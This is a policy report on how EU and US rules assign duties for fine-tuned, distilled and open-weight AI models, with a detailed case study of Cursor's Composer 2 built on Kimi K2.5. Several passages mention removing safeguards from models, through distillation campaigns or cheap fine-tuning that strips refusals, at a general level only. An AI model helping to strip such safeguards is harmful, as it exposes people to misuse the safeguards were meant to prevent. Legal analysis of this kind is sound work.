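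*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The periods overlap, so the two figures should not be added. Anthropic alleged that the aim was to improve Alibaba's Qwen models, and it counted seven Chinese laboratories in all, according to the radio station WDEZ.

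Even the largest of these campaigns would add little to a student model's compute count. If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens and the teacher had 2 × 10^11 active parameters, generating the tokens took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the 10^25 threshold. A student that was below the threshold without the data would almost certainly stay below it.

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. It complains that these companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, and that their student models are unlikely to keep its safeguards against uses such as weapons development. The second complaint is plausible, since many safeguards are filters and account checks separate from the model's answers, and distillation doesn't copy them. In its letter, Anthropic also warned that distillation would help Chinese companies sooner reach the cyber capabilities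 of Mythos Preview, one of its most advanced models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and "sooner" could mean a month or two years.

The agencies' advisory supports the general accusation, but at least one detail is puzzling. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, although both teachers came out months after the original R1 and could only have taught later versions. Few Chinese replies have reached the English-language press, but *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

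The dispute also shows that a rule of inheritance by distillation would be hard to apply. Uren describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to American models in China and sell logs of their customers' conversations to model developers. Some charge for a leading model but secretly send requests to a cheaper one. A developer that buys these logs may not know which model wrote them or whether it was a systemic-risk model. The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so a student model may learn less than one would expect from the number of exchanges.

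### Designation by the Commission

Strictly, a student that matches the most advanced models belongs to the systemic-risk class whatever its compute, because the Act's first condition concerns capabilities. But without the presumption, its developer has little reason to report this, and the European Commission's FAQ presents that condition as a matter of compute. The Commission could still designate the student under Annex XIII of the Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the types of input and output among the criteria. None of these concerns a teacher, so evidence of distillation could lead the Commission to look at a student but would not be enough to classify it. The Commission would also have to make the case itself,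 whereas a provider over the compute threshold has to notify it. If the student's weights are public, thousands of people may have downloaded them before the Commission decides.

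## What happens when the base model's weights are public?

Anyone with a model's weights can run and change the model without its developer's help, and can train away the safeguards the developer built in. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the oversight it would have of fine-tuning through its own API, and it cannot recall copies that other people hold.

The regulator also loses some of its power, because recalling an open-weight model from the market does little more than close the official download page. But publication settles who counts as the modifier, which is unclear for fine-tuning through an API. An outsider who trains a downloaded copy controls the weights, so the one-third test clearly applies.

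### The open-source exemptions

The AI Act reduces the ordinary duties of providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence. The legislators reasoned that such models help research and innovation and are already fairly transparent. These providers do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for firms that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because a model's weights reveal little about that data.

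To qualify, the provider must publish the weights together with information about the model's architecture and use. The provider must not charge for the model, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer's description of its model as "open" does not affect whether the model qualifies. The table shows how the European Commission treats some common licence terms and business practices in its guidelines.

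| Term or practice | Compatible with the exemptions? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Users must share modified versions on the same or comparable terms | Yes |
| Proportionate safety terms that restrict seriously risky uses | Yes |
| Optional paid support or premium tools | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| Extra licence needed above a certain number of users | No |
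| Separate licence needed for some commercial uses | No |
| Model available only on the provider's own paid or ad-funded platform | No |
| Users must hand over personal data, except strictly for security | No |

The exemptions do not apply to providers of systemic-risk models, who have all the ordinary duties as well as the heavier ones. The 10^25 threshold matters more to an open developer than to a closed one, because crossing it also ends the exemptions. If the Commission later accepted a rebuttal, the model would leave the systemic-risk class and the exemptions should return, although the guidelines do not address this.

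### Publishing a derivative or selling it

Whether a modifier publishes its version or sells it matters under these rules only if the modifier has become a provider.

Suppose a company starts from an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2.5 × 10^24, or 42%, to improve it. The company becomes a provider, but the total is 8.5 × 10^24, so the model is not classed as a systemic risk. If the company publishes the new weights under a free licence, it needs only a copyright policy for the data it added and a summary of that data. If it keeps the weights and sells access, it must also document the modification and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative.

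Selling a closed version of an open model is legitimate. The Commission even expects a free licence to let people redistribute their versions on closed terms, unless the licence requires them to share on the same terms. But the documentation that the closed modifier is supposed to supplement may not exist, as with older models in the transition period. Here the reason is that the exemptions excused the original developer from writing it. The published information about architecture and use will help, but it need not cover how the developer trained and tested the model. The company's customers could therefore get detailed documentation of the modifier's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training and very little about the original developer's 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

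Now suppose the company uses 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and the exemptions no longer apply. The company has the same legal duties whether it publishes the model or sells it, but publishing makes them harder to perform, because the company must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life, including after it has lost control of the weights.

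The base model's licence can also disqualify everyone who builds on the model from the exemptions. If the licence requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, and modifiers must pass that term on, no modified version can qualify as free and open-source.

Many publishers of modified models are individuals, and the Act may not apply to them. A model is on the EU market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". Free supply can count, as when a company gives away weights to attract customers, but a student who uploads a modified model as a hobby is probably not covered. When volunteers make a model together, the Commission would usually treat the group's coordinator as the provider, although it would look at each case.

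### Becoming a provider without changing the model

A company can also become a provider without training anything. Normally, if a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another non-EU firm that builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission regards the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including for products that others intend to sell there, the firm that integrated the model is its provider.

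Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and forbids its use in the EU. A software firm builds the unmodified model into a translation app and sells the app in Spain. The firm used no training compute, but it becomes the provider of a model at five times the threshold. It must notify the Commission, take on the systemic-risk duties, and report the compute of a training run in which it had no part. Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to its modification, but it does not reduce this firm's obligations because the firm modified nothing. By contrast, a firm that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a similar model whose developer had not excluded the EU would normally have no duties, because it used only 30% of the original model's training compute.

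The Commission says it treats the model as on the EU market to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the EU complies with the Act. The exception follows fairly naturally from that aim, because if the developer has withdrawn, only the firm selling the product is left to answer for the model. It also gives firms a reason to avoid models whose developers want to stay outside EU law. The drawback is that a developer can pass its duties to its users with one sentence in a licence.

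The developer of a closed model can enforce an exclusion of the EU market by refusing European customers. It is much harder to say what counts as a clear exclusion when the weights are public. The Commission says that uploading a model to a public repository for download on the EU market places it on that market. A developer that forbids European use in its licence but posts the weights on a website that Europeans use might therefore remain the provider. A developer that also blocked downloads from the EU would have a stronger case that it had excluded that market.

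The integrator could not rely on the open-source exemptions even for a small model, because a licence that forbids use in the EU does not count as free under the Act. The clause covers firms that build a model into a system, but does not mention someone who lightly fine-tunes an excluded model and publishes the new weights in the EU. Their modification falls far below the one-third threshold, and the original developer has withdrawn, so the modified model may have no provider until somebody builds a product with it.

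### Cursor's Composer 2

The one-third test now has a plausible commercial case. In March 2026, Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model named Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the model's origin after outsiders noticed it, and that co-founder Aman Sanger conceded it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

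eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) adds the important number. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. According to The Decoder, the quarter referred to "pretraining" alone. eWeek's version is more likely, because Cursor did a great deal besides pre-training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases, further pre-training on a data set consisting mainly of code and then large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks, in which Cursor updated all the model's weights.

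The technical report gives no compute total, but Moonshot's figures allow an estimate. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model uses 32 billion parameters for any given token, out of about a trillion. Moonshot pre-trained its predecessor, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens. The Commission's approximation gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Moonshot then trained K2.5 on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, which took the same amount of compute again. It also trained the model on about 0.7 trillion tokens of long documents, videos and reasoning, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, describes this training as a continuation from K2's weights. The compute used to train reused weights counts, so the estimate for K2.5 is about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This leaves out reinforcement learning and the separate training of the part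 that processes images, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

The estimate of Cursor's own compute depends on what Robinson's quarter included. Cursor used about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the quarter covered all the compute behind K2.5, and about half that if it covered only the training that turned K2 into K2.5. The same uncertainty affects Composer 2.5, released in May, which starts from the same version of K2.5 according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of that model's compute at 85%. All the figures below are estimates.

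| Model | What the published share counts as the base | Cursor's own compute | Relative to K2.5's 5.9 × 10^24 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | K2 and K2.5 training | 1.8 × 10^25 | 300% | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2 | K2.5 training only | 9.0 × 10^24 | 150% | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | K2 and K2.5 training | 3.3 × 10^25 | 570% | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | K2.5 training only | 1.7 × 10^25 | 290% | 2.3 × 10^25 |

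The one-third threshold for K2.5 is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cursor's compute was several times that on every estimate. Strictly, only the compute that directly updates weights counts for an ordinary base model, and much of Cursor's compute must have gone into generating attempts at coding tasks. But even on the lowest estimate, Cursor would pass the threshold if a quarter of its compute went into updating weights. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) stated that no public model met the AI Office's draft threshold for modifiers, then about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Less than a year later, Cursor had used more than two thousand times that amount.

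Cursor is also clearly the modifier. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot said that Cursor accessed K2.5 through a platform hosted by Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". A licence does not mean that Cursor acted on Moonshot's behalf. Fireworks ran the model to generate attempts, while Cursor's own cluster calculated the changes to the weights and sent them to Fireworks after every step. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's later questions and answers consider operational control as well as the size of the modification. Both factors indicate that Cursor is the modifier.

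Cursor would struggle to argue that Composer 2 is a specialised coding tool and so not a general-purpose model. The Commission treats code as text, and its examples of narrow models include ones that transcribe speech or play chess. Composer 2 plans projects, searches the web and answers questions about software in ordinary language, and there is little reason to think that training on code erased everything else K2.5 had learned.

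Cursor is therefore the provider if it offers Composer 2 to customers in the EU, as it presumably does. It does not inherit a presumption from K2.5, which appears to have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission has designated K2.5. But Composer 2's total training compute is above 10^25 FLOP on both estimates, so the Act presumes it has high-impact capabilities. Cursor would have had to notify the Commission, probably before training finished, and the open-source exemptions would not have helped because Composer 2 is closed. Cursor is not publicly known to have done this, though it could have notified the Commission without announcing it.

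The total is the least certain part of this. In the lower estimate for Composer 2, the total would fall below the threshold only if Cursor's real compute were less than half the estimated figure. Robinson made his "about a quarter" remark publicly during a controversy, and he may have been counting money or chip time instead of operations. Composer 2.5 leaves more room for error.

Cursor would find it awkward to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model trails the leaders, because its technical report calls Composer 2 "a frontier-level coding model." On CursorBench, the company's own test based on its engineers' real work, K2.5 scored 36.0, Composer 2 scored 61.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Cursor would do better to argue that a model can be excellent at coding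 without matching the most advanced models overall. How much Composer 2 improves on K2.5 is also uncertain, because on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug-fixing, Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5.

Cursor's initial silence about the base model also matters. In the lower estimate, Cursor's own training took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total exceeds the threshold only when Moonshot's earlier compute is included. If nobody had noticed the traces of Kimi, a regulator looking at Cursor's training alone could have concluded that the presumption did not apply. The base model's public weights don't solve this, because Cursor's model is closed and outsiders cannot compare the two.

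Moonshot remains the provider of K2.5 and, on these estimates, has no systemic-risk duties for it. Whether it benefits from the open-source exemptions depends on K2.5's licence. The Decoder reports that Cursor's commercial licence ran through Fireworks. If some commercial users must obtain a separate licence, K2.5 is not free in the Act's sense and Moonshot has the ordinary documentation duties. If Cursor was only buying an optional hosting service, the arrangement does not affect Moonshot's eligibility for the exemptions.

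Cursor may not remain a modifier for long. In May it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more compute. Cursor would be that model's original developer, so identifying its provider would not require the one-third test.

### Who should answer for derivatives?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) is the most thorough treatment of this question. It compares three options. Governments could put duties on modifiers, require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or regulate neither and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law.

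The argument for making the original developer responsible is mostly practical. There are few such developers, and they generally have the money and expertise to reduce risks. They can also take some precautions once for everybody, so if a developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, every copy and derivative starts without it. Williams and colleagues expect that original developers will need to have duties to address modification, and suggest that these could include limits on what others may change.

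Limits of that kind don't work well for published weights because the developer can't enforce them. It can only act before release, by choosing its training data, fine-tuning its own model as an attacker would to see how dangerous it could become, and deciding whether to publish at all. Williams and colleagues warn that developers who are held responsible for others' modifications may become overly restrictive. For an open-weight developer, the most obvious way to do that is to stop publishing weights.

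Under the EU AI Act, an open developer qualifies for the exemptions only if anyone may modify its model freely. The contract terms that Orrick recommends for controlling modification would probably disqualify the developer, although the Commission allows proportionate safety terms on use. So a developer gets the exemptions by giving up most of the legal control that would make it reasonable to hold the developer responsible.

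Open-weight developers have their own reasons to welcome large derivatives. In its statement on Composer 2, Moonshot wrote that it was "proud" to provide the foundation, and called Cursor's further training "the open model ecosystem we love to support". Moonshot also had a commercial interest in the partnership, and it was congratulating a customer, not discussing liability. Still, that ecosystem would be hard to sustain if Moonshot had to assess the risks of training it did not design, on data it had never seen.

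The argument for making the modifier responsible is that it made the change, knows what data and rewards it used, and can test the result. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could be required to test for new dangerous capabilities and report risks and incidents. They also note that modifiers are numerous, varied and spread around the world, and that many are too small to bear much regulation. Modifiers may also know too little about the base model to find its risks, a problem that public weights only partly solve.

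If every small modifier is exempt, however, and only the original developer has duties, the regulator has nobody to act against when a modification turns out badly. Fine-tuning an open-weight model has sometimes changed its capabilities quickly and materially, even with a fairly small data set, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog. Williams and colleagues therefore advise governments to watch modifiers and be ready to impose targeted duties on those who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. They doubt that voluntary guidance and compensation law would be enough. Compensation law seems especially weak for public weights, since a victim may be unable to find out who modified the model.

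The case for holding the modifier responsible is strongest for a company like Cursor, a single, well-funded firm with paying customers. By every estimate, it used more compute than the original developer, Moonshot, which could not have predicted the result. Few objections to regulating modifiers apply to such a company, but the objections apply fully to someone who spends an afternoon fine-tuning the same weights at home. The original developer should be responsible for what that person can bring out of the model, because it can test for this at little expense before release.

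The EU's rules handle the first case fairly well, provided that the modifier discloses which model it started from. They handle the second only when the base model is in the systemic-risk class. K2.5, trained with about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, probably is not in that class, so neither Moonshot nor the person fine-tuning the model had a duty under the Act to find out how an afternoon of fine-tuning could change it.

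## How do American laws treat fine-tuned and derived models?

Cursor is a Californian company, but California's law on advanced models does not apply to Composer 2. The law's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and even the highest estimate for Cursor's later Composer 2.5 is 3.9 × 10^25. New York's legislators and the sponsors of a leading federal bill chose the same threshold as California.

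Most American rules define a "frontier model" by its training compute and give duties to the company that trained it. A company above the compute threshold has no presumption to rebut, because showing that its model is harmless would not release it from those duties. The threshold determines which companies have to check whether their models are dangerous, and crossing it is not itself a finding of danger.

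Suppose a firm that has trained no other large models downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, trains it with another 10^25 and sells access to the result. The modified model's total is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the firm used 5% as much compute as the original training. If a chip averages 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour, the firm's training costs about $14 million and the original training about $280 million. In the EU, the firm would be far below the one-third threshold, here about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would not be a provider unless the European Commission found a significant change.

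### SB 1047 and its derivatives

California's Senate Bill 1047 had the most detailed American rules on modified models. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill is still useful because it specified who would be responsible for a modified model above and below its fine-tuning threshold.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defines a "covered model" as either a model trained using more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or a model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Developers were to estimate both costs from average cloud prices when the training or fine-tuning began.

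A lighter modification produces only a "covered model derivative". According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the July 2024 version put copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP in this group, along with copies changed after training by some other method. A quantised copy would therefore have been a derivative however much the modifier spent on it.

A late version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* barred the original developer from making its model, or a derivative of it, available for commercial or public use if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Foley & Lardner had pointed out that the July version did not mention private use. The late version appears to close that gap by also restricting a developer's own use of the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

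In the example, the firm uses 10^25 FLOP, a third of what the bill required for a new covered model. The result would have been a derivative, so the original developer would have been responsible for it and the firm would have had no duties. If the firm had used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $56 million, it would have become the developer of a new covered model and needed its own safety plan. The $10 million condition would rarely have mattered, since 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million at these prices.

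The main advantage of this arrangement over the EU's rules is that it left no gap in responsibility between the two companies. Its drawback is that the original developer would have remained responsible for its model even after a stranger had used 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, almost three times the amount at which the EU presumes an entire model to be dangerous.

The bill's standard of care made this less harsh than it sounds. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentator's reading of the final bill, a developer only had to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in American common law, and nobody had to "prove" anything. A developer that tested how its model behaved after cheap fine-tuning would probably have met that standard, even if it failed to foresee the effects of $40 million of somebody else's training. The drafters also limited the duty to be able to shut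 a model down. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the duty covers copies and derivatives only on computers within the developer's custody, control or possession, so it would not have applied to copies that strangers had downloaded.

### From a quarter to a fixed line

An earlier version of SB 1047 used a relative test, much like the one the European Commission later adopted. A modifier became responsible after using a quarter of the base model's training compute. The original developer therefore had to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had reached that threshold. Mowshowitz summarised this duty as telling people the training compute "so we can divide by four".

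By July 2024 California's drafters had replaced the threshold of a quarter of the base model's compute with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The Commission did the opposite a year later, replacing the fixed thresholds in its April 2025 draft with a share of the base model's compute. California's fixed threshold for modifications was 30% of its threshold for a covered model, and those in the Commission's draft were similarly a third of its own thresholds.

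For the example's base model, a quarter of the training compute would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the fixed line was stricter. It gets even stricter relative to the base model as base models grow. For one trained with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a modifier would become responsible after adding only 0.6% more compute. The original developer would then not be responsible for quite small changes to a very powerful model, which seems backwards.

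A fixed compute threshold is easier for modifiers to apply. A modifier that knows its base is a covered model only needs to compare its own compute with the threshold. The EU's one-third test also depends on the base model's training compute, which modifiers often do not know.

### An exemption that had to allow for fine-tuning

The first versions of SB 1047 came closer to a rebuttable presumption than any other American text discussed here. Under the April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. In effect, the bill treated a model above the threshold as dangerous until its developer concluded otherwise. The developer decided this itself and could do so before training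 began, whereas in the EU the Commission decides.

Only models that were not derivatives could qualify for an exemption, but this mattered little to modifiers, who had no duties to be exempted from. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on the early bill, made the same point to critics who thought the bill would outlaw open models. It said that most open models are derivatives with no requirements at all, and that if somebody starts from one of Meta's Llama models, its safety is Meta's responsibility.

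According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, "hazardous capability" included abilities that would appear only after fine-tuning or other changes, so the original developer's determination had to allow for what others might do. The listed harms included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, where the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model.

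Under the early version of SB 1047, a developer's rebuttal of the presumption also covered modified versions of its model, because the developer had to consider modification before claiming the exemption. In the EU, an accepted rebuttal seems to cover only the developer's own model. California's approach protected the public better but made the exemption much harder to get, particularly for developers that planned to publish their weights, since few could reasonably rule out that a stranger might give the model dangerous capabilities with months of training.

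The exemption did not survive into the final bill, where reasonable care took its place.

### SB 53 counts the base model but not the modifier

Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, the following year. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. The drafters dropped the category of derivative models, so modifying a model matters mainly for how the law counts compute.

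That count includes the initial training and later fine-tuning or other modifications, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The definitions, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, refer to "the original training run" without requiring that the same company carried it out, so the base model's compute appears to count. The modified model in the example has a total of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is a frontier model.

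However, the firm is probably not a frontier developer. The law limits that status to a person who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the 10^26 threshold. The firm used a tenth of that. It would have no duties under the Act unless it added more than 10^26 FLOP itself, which is over half of what the original developer used.

A regulator could argue that the specification includes the rule for counting, so the original run counts towards the firm's total. The regulator would then have to treat the firm as having "used" compute that another company bought and ran. This reading would also make anyone who spent a night fine-tuning this base model a frontier developer, because the base model's compute alone already exceeds the threshold. A court would very likely choose the narrower reading.

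The original developer still has some responsibility for what others do with its model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's own development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will contribute to a disaster, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An open-weight developer's assessment should therefore account for cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals, but probably not for $14 million of further training.

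SB 53 therefore handles quick fine-tuning fairly well, through the developer that published the original model. But it requires no one to assess the version made by the firm in the example, even though that version meets the law's definition of a frontier model.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act began with a different approach. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments that lawmakers would pass later. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

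The December version explicitly covered distilled models. According to the legal news service JD Supra, it defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities.

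A student model that met this description inherited frontier status by definition, and its developer could not change that by showing that the model was safe. The words "similar capabilities" limited the clause, since a student that learned only customer service from its teacher would not have qualified. But New York would have had to show that the capabilities were similar, and developers could have disputed how similar they had to be.

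A student as large as its teacher also fell outside the definition, even if it had learned everything the teacher could do. So did a student whose distillation used less than $5 million of compute. Generating 100 billion tokens with a 200-billion-parameter teacher and fine-tuning an existing model of the same size on them takes about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $220,000 of compute. A student trained from scratch with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $11 million and exceeded the minimum.

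Even then, the Act applied only to large developers, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as companies that spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in aggregate. A start-up that distilled a single powerful student model for $11 million would have had no duties under the Act. The clause would mainly have stopped big laboratories from avoiding the Act by releasing distilled versions of their models, and would have done much less about new competitors that learned from those models.

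The March amendment removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition. A company's status as a large frontier developer now depends on whether its annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Distillation on its own no longer makes a student a frontier model, which brings New York close to the Commission's exclusion of the teacher's training. The amendment was mainly meant to match California law, so the removal is little evidence of whether the clause would have worked. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* presents the amendment as a way to ease compliance for companies that operate in several states.

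The two versions of the Act probably lead to the same result for the firm in the example, but for different reasons. Under the December version, the modified model was a frontier model if the base model's compute counted. The firm's $14 million exceeded the $5 million threshold, but its total spending was far below $100 million unless it had other large training runs. Under the March version, New York uses California's definition of a frontier model, so the modified model qualifies, but the firm probably does not count as its frontier developer.

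New York's amendments to the RAISE bill also give open-weight developers somewhat more reason to consider how people might modify their models. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the original bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That would usually have excluded harm a stranger caused after months of further training. The amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which depends on whether the risk is foreseeable and material.

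### Export controls on weights

The federal government briefly tried to control model weights as goods. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued a rule on advanced chips and AI models. The rule controlled the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and exempted models with freely available weights, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

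BIS closed an obvious loophole in this kind of control, which would have let a company abroad fine-tune a controlled model slightly and call the result a new one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule covered weights produced abroad in plants that relied on certain American-controlled equipment, and that further training, such as fine-tuning, did not change their status. Quantisation did not change it either. Anyone who wanted to export modified weights therefore needed to consider the control, however small the modification.

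The export rule came closer than any other American rule to the EU's approach, in which a modified model inherits a presumption of dangerous capability, and it went further. It set no minimum amount of training, and a fine-tuned model stayed controlled even if the fine-tuning had removed every dangerous ability. This is easier to justify for exports than for safety duties, because a buyer of the modified weights may be able to restore what the fine-tuning removed, and the government wanted to keep that ability out of certain hands.

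The firm in the example starts from published weights, which raises the opposite question of whether a modified version it keeps secret is a controlled closed model or a modified copy of an exempt one. The clause that ArentFox Schiff describes does not settle this, because it concerns weights that were already controlled. The modified version would probably have been exempt, since anyone abroad could already download the base model that accounted for 95% of its compute, and controlling the remainder would have protected little. A firm that doubled the base model's compute would have had a much weaker claim to the exemption.

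The question stopped mattering in practice within months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, is the most detailed of the federal proposals. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The modified model in the example is therefore a frontier model, as it is under California's law.

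The firm's status is less clear under the bill than under California's law. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specification, but omits California's explicit condition that the person itself used that much. The firm has no duties if only its own compute counts. If the base model's compute also counts, anyone who fine-tunes that model at all becomes a frontier developer, subject to penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) seems to support the second reading, because it defines a frontier developer simply as an entity that has trained such a model. But a court would hesitate to impose federal penalties on a hobbyist because of another company's training run, so the first reading is again more likely.

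The bill's drafting makes it harder to interpret. It numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter, so readers have to infer that "subsection (l)" means the twelfth definition. Its rule for counting compute also uses the term "substantial modification", which the bill defines without reference to compute. The definition covers any significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as releasing the weights, adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune the model.

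Under this definition, a developer modifies its own model by allowing others to modify it. Before or when it deploys the modified model, it must publish a report that includes its risk assessments. This timing is sensible because the developer still controls the weights. Responsibility for fine-tuning through an API is also clearer than under the EU's rules, because the developer must assess the service when launching it, whatever the legal status of each customer's version.

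The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria for deciding when a modification is substantial. Those criteria would determine when a frontier developer must publish a new report, but not whether an outsider who modifies a model is a frontier developer.

That second question has serious consequences in an emergency. According to Trahan's summary, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have the burden of justifying the order. The EU's presumption puts the burden on the developer instead.

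The Secretary could issue such orders only to frontier developers, and the bill makes these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose the firm in the example discovers that its version can design dangerous pathogens but refuses to withdraw it. On the narrower reading, the firm is not a frontier developer, so the Secretary could not issue an order against it, and no other federal body could act on those grounds. An order against the original developer would not affect the firm's copy.

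Some duties depend on a company's revenue and AI spending. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and its safety framework must apply to each of its frontier models. If such a company added 10^25 FLOP to a competitor's open-weight model, the result would arguably be one of its frontier models. The start-up in the example could make the same modification and have no duty to assess it.

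Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act, which may have changed these definitions. The July bill would have blocked state rules on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, including, according to the summary, those in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The revised version would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

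### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two newer federal proposals so far offer modifiers little guidance. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. In the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, he describes its subject as the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. Transformer reports that developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

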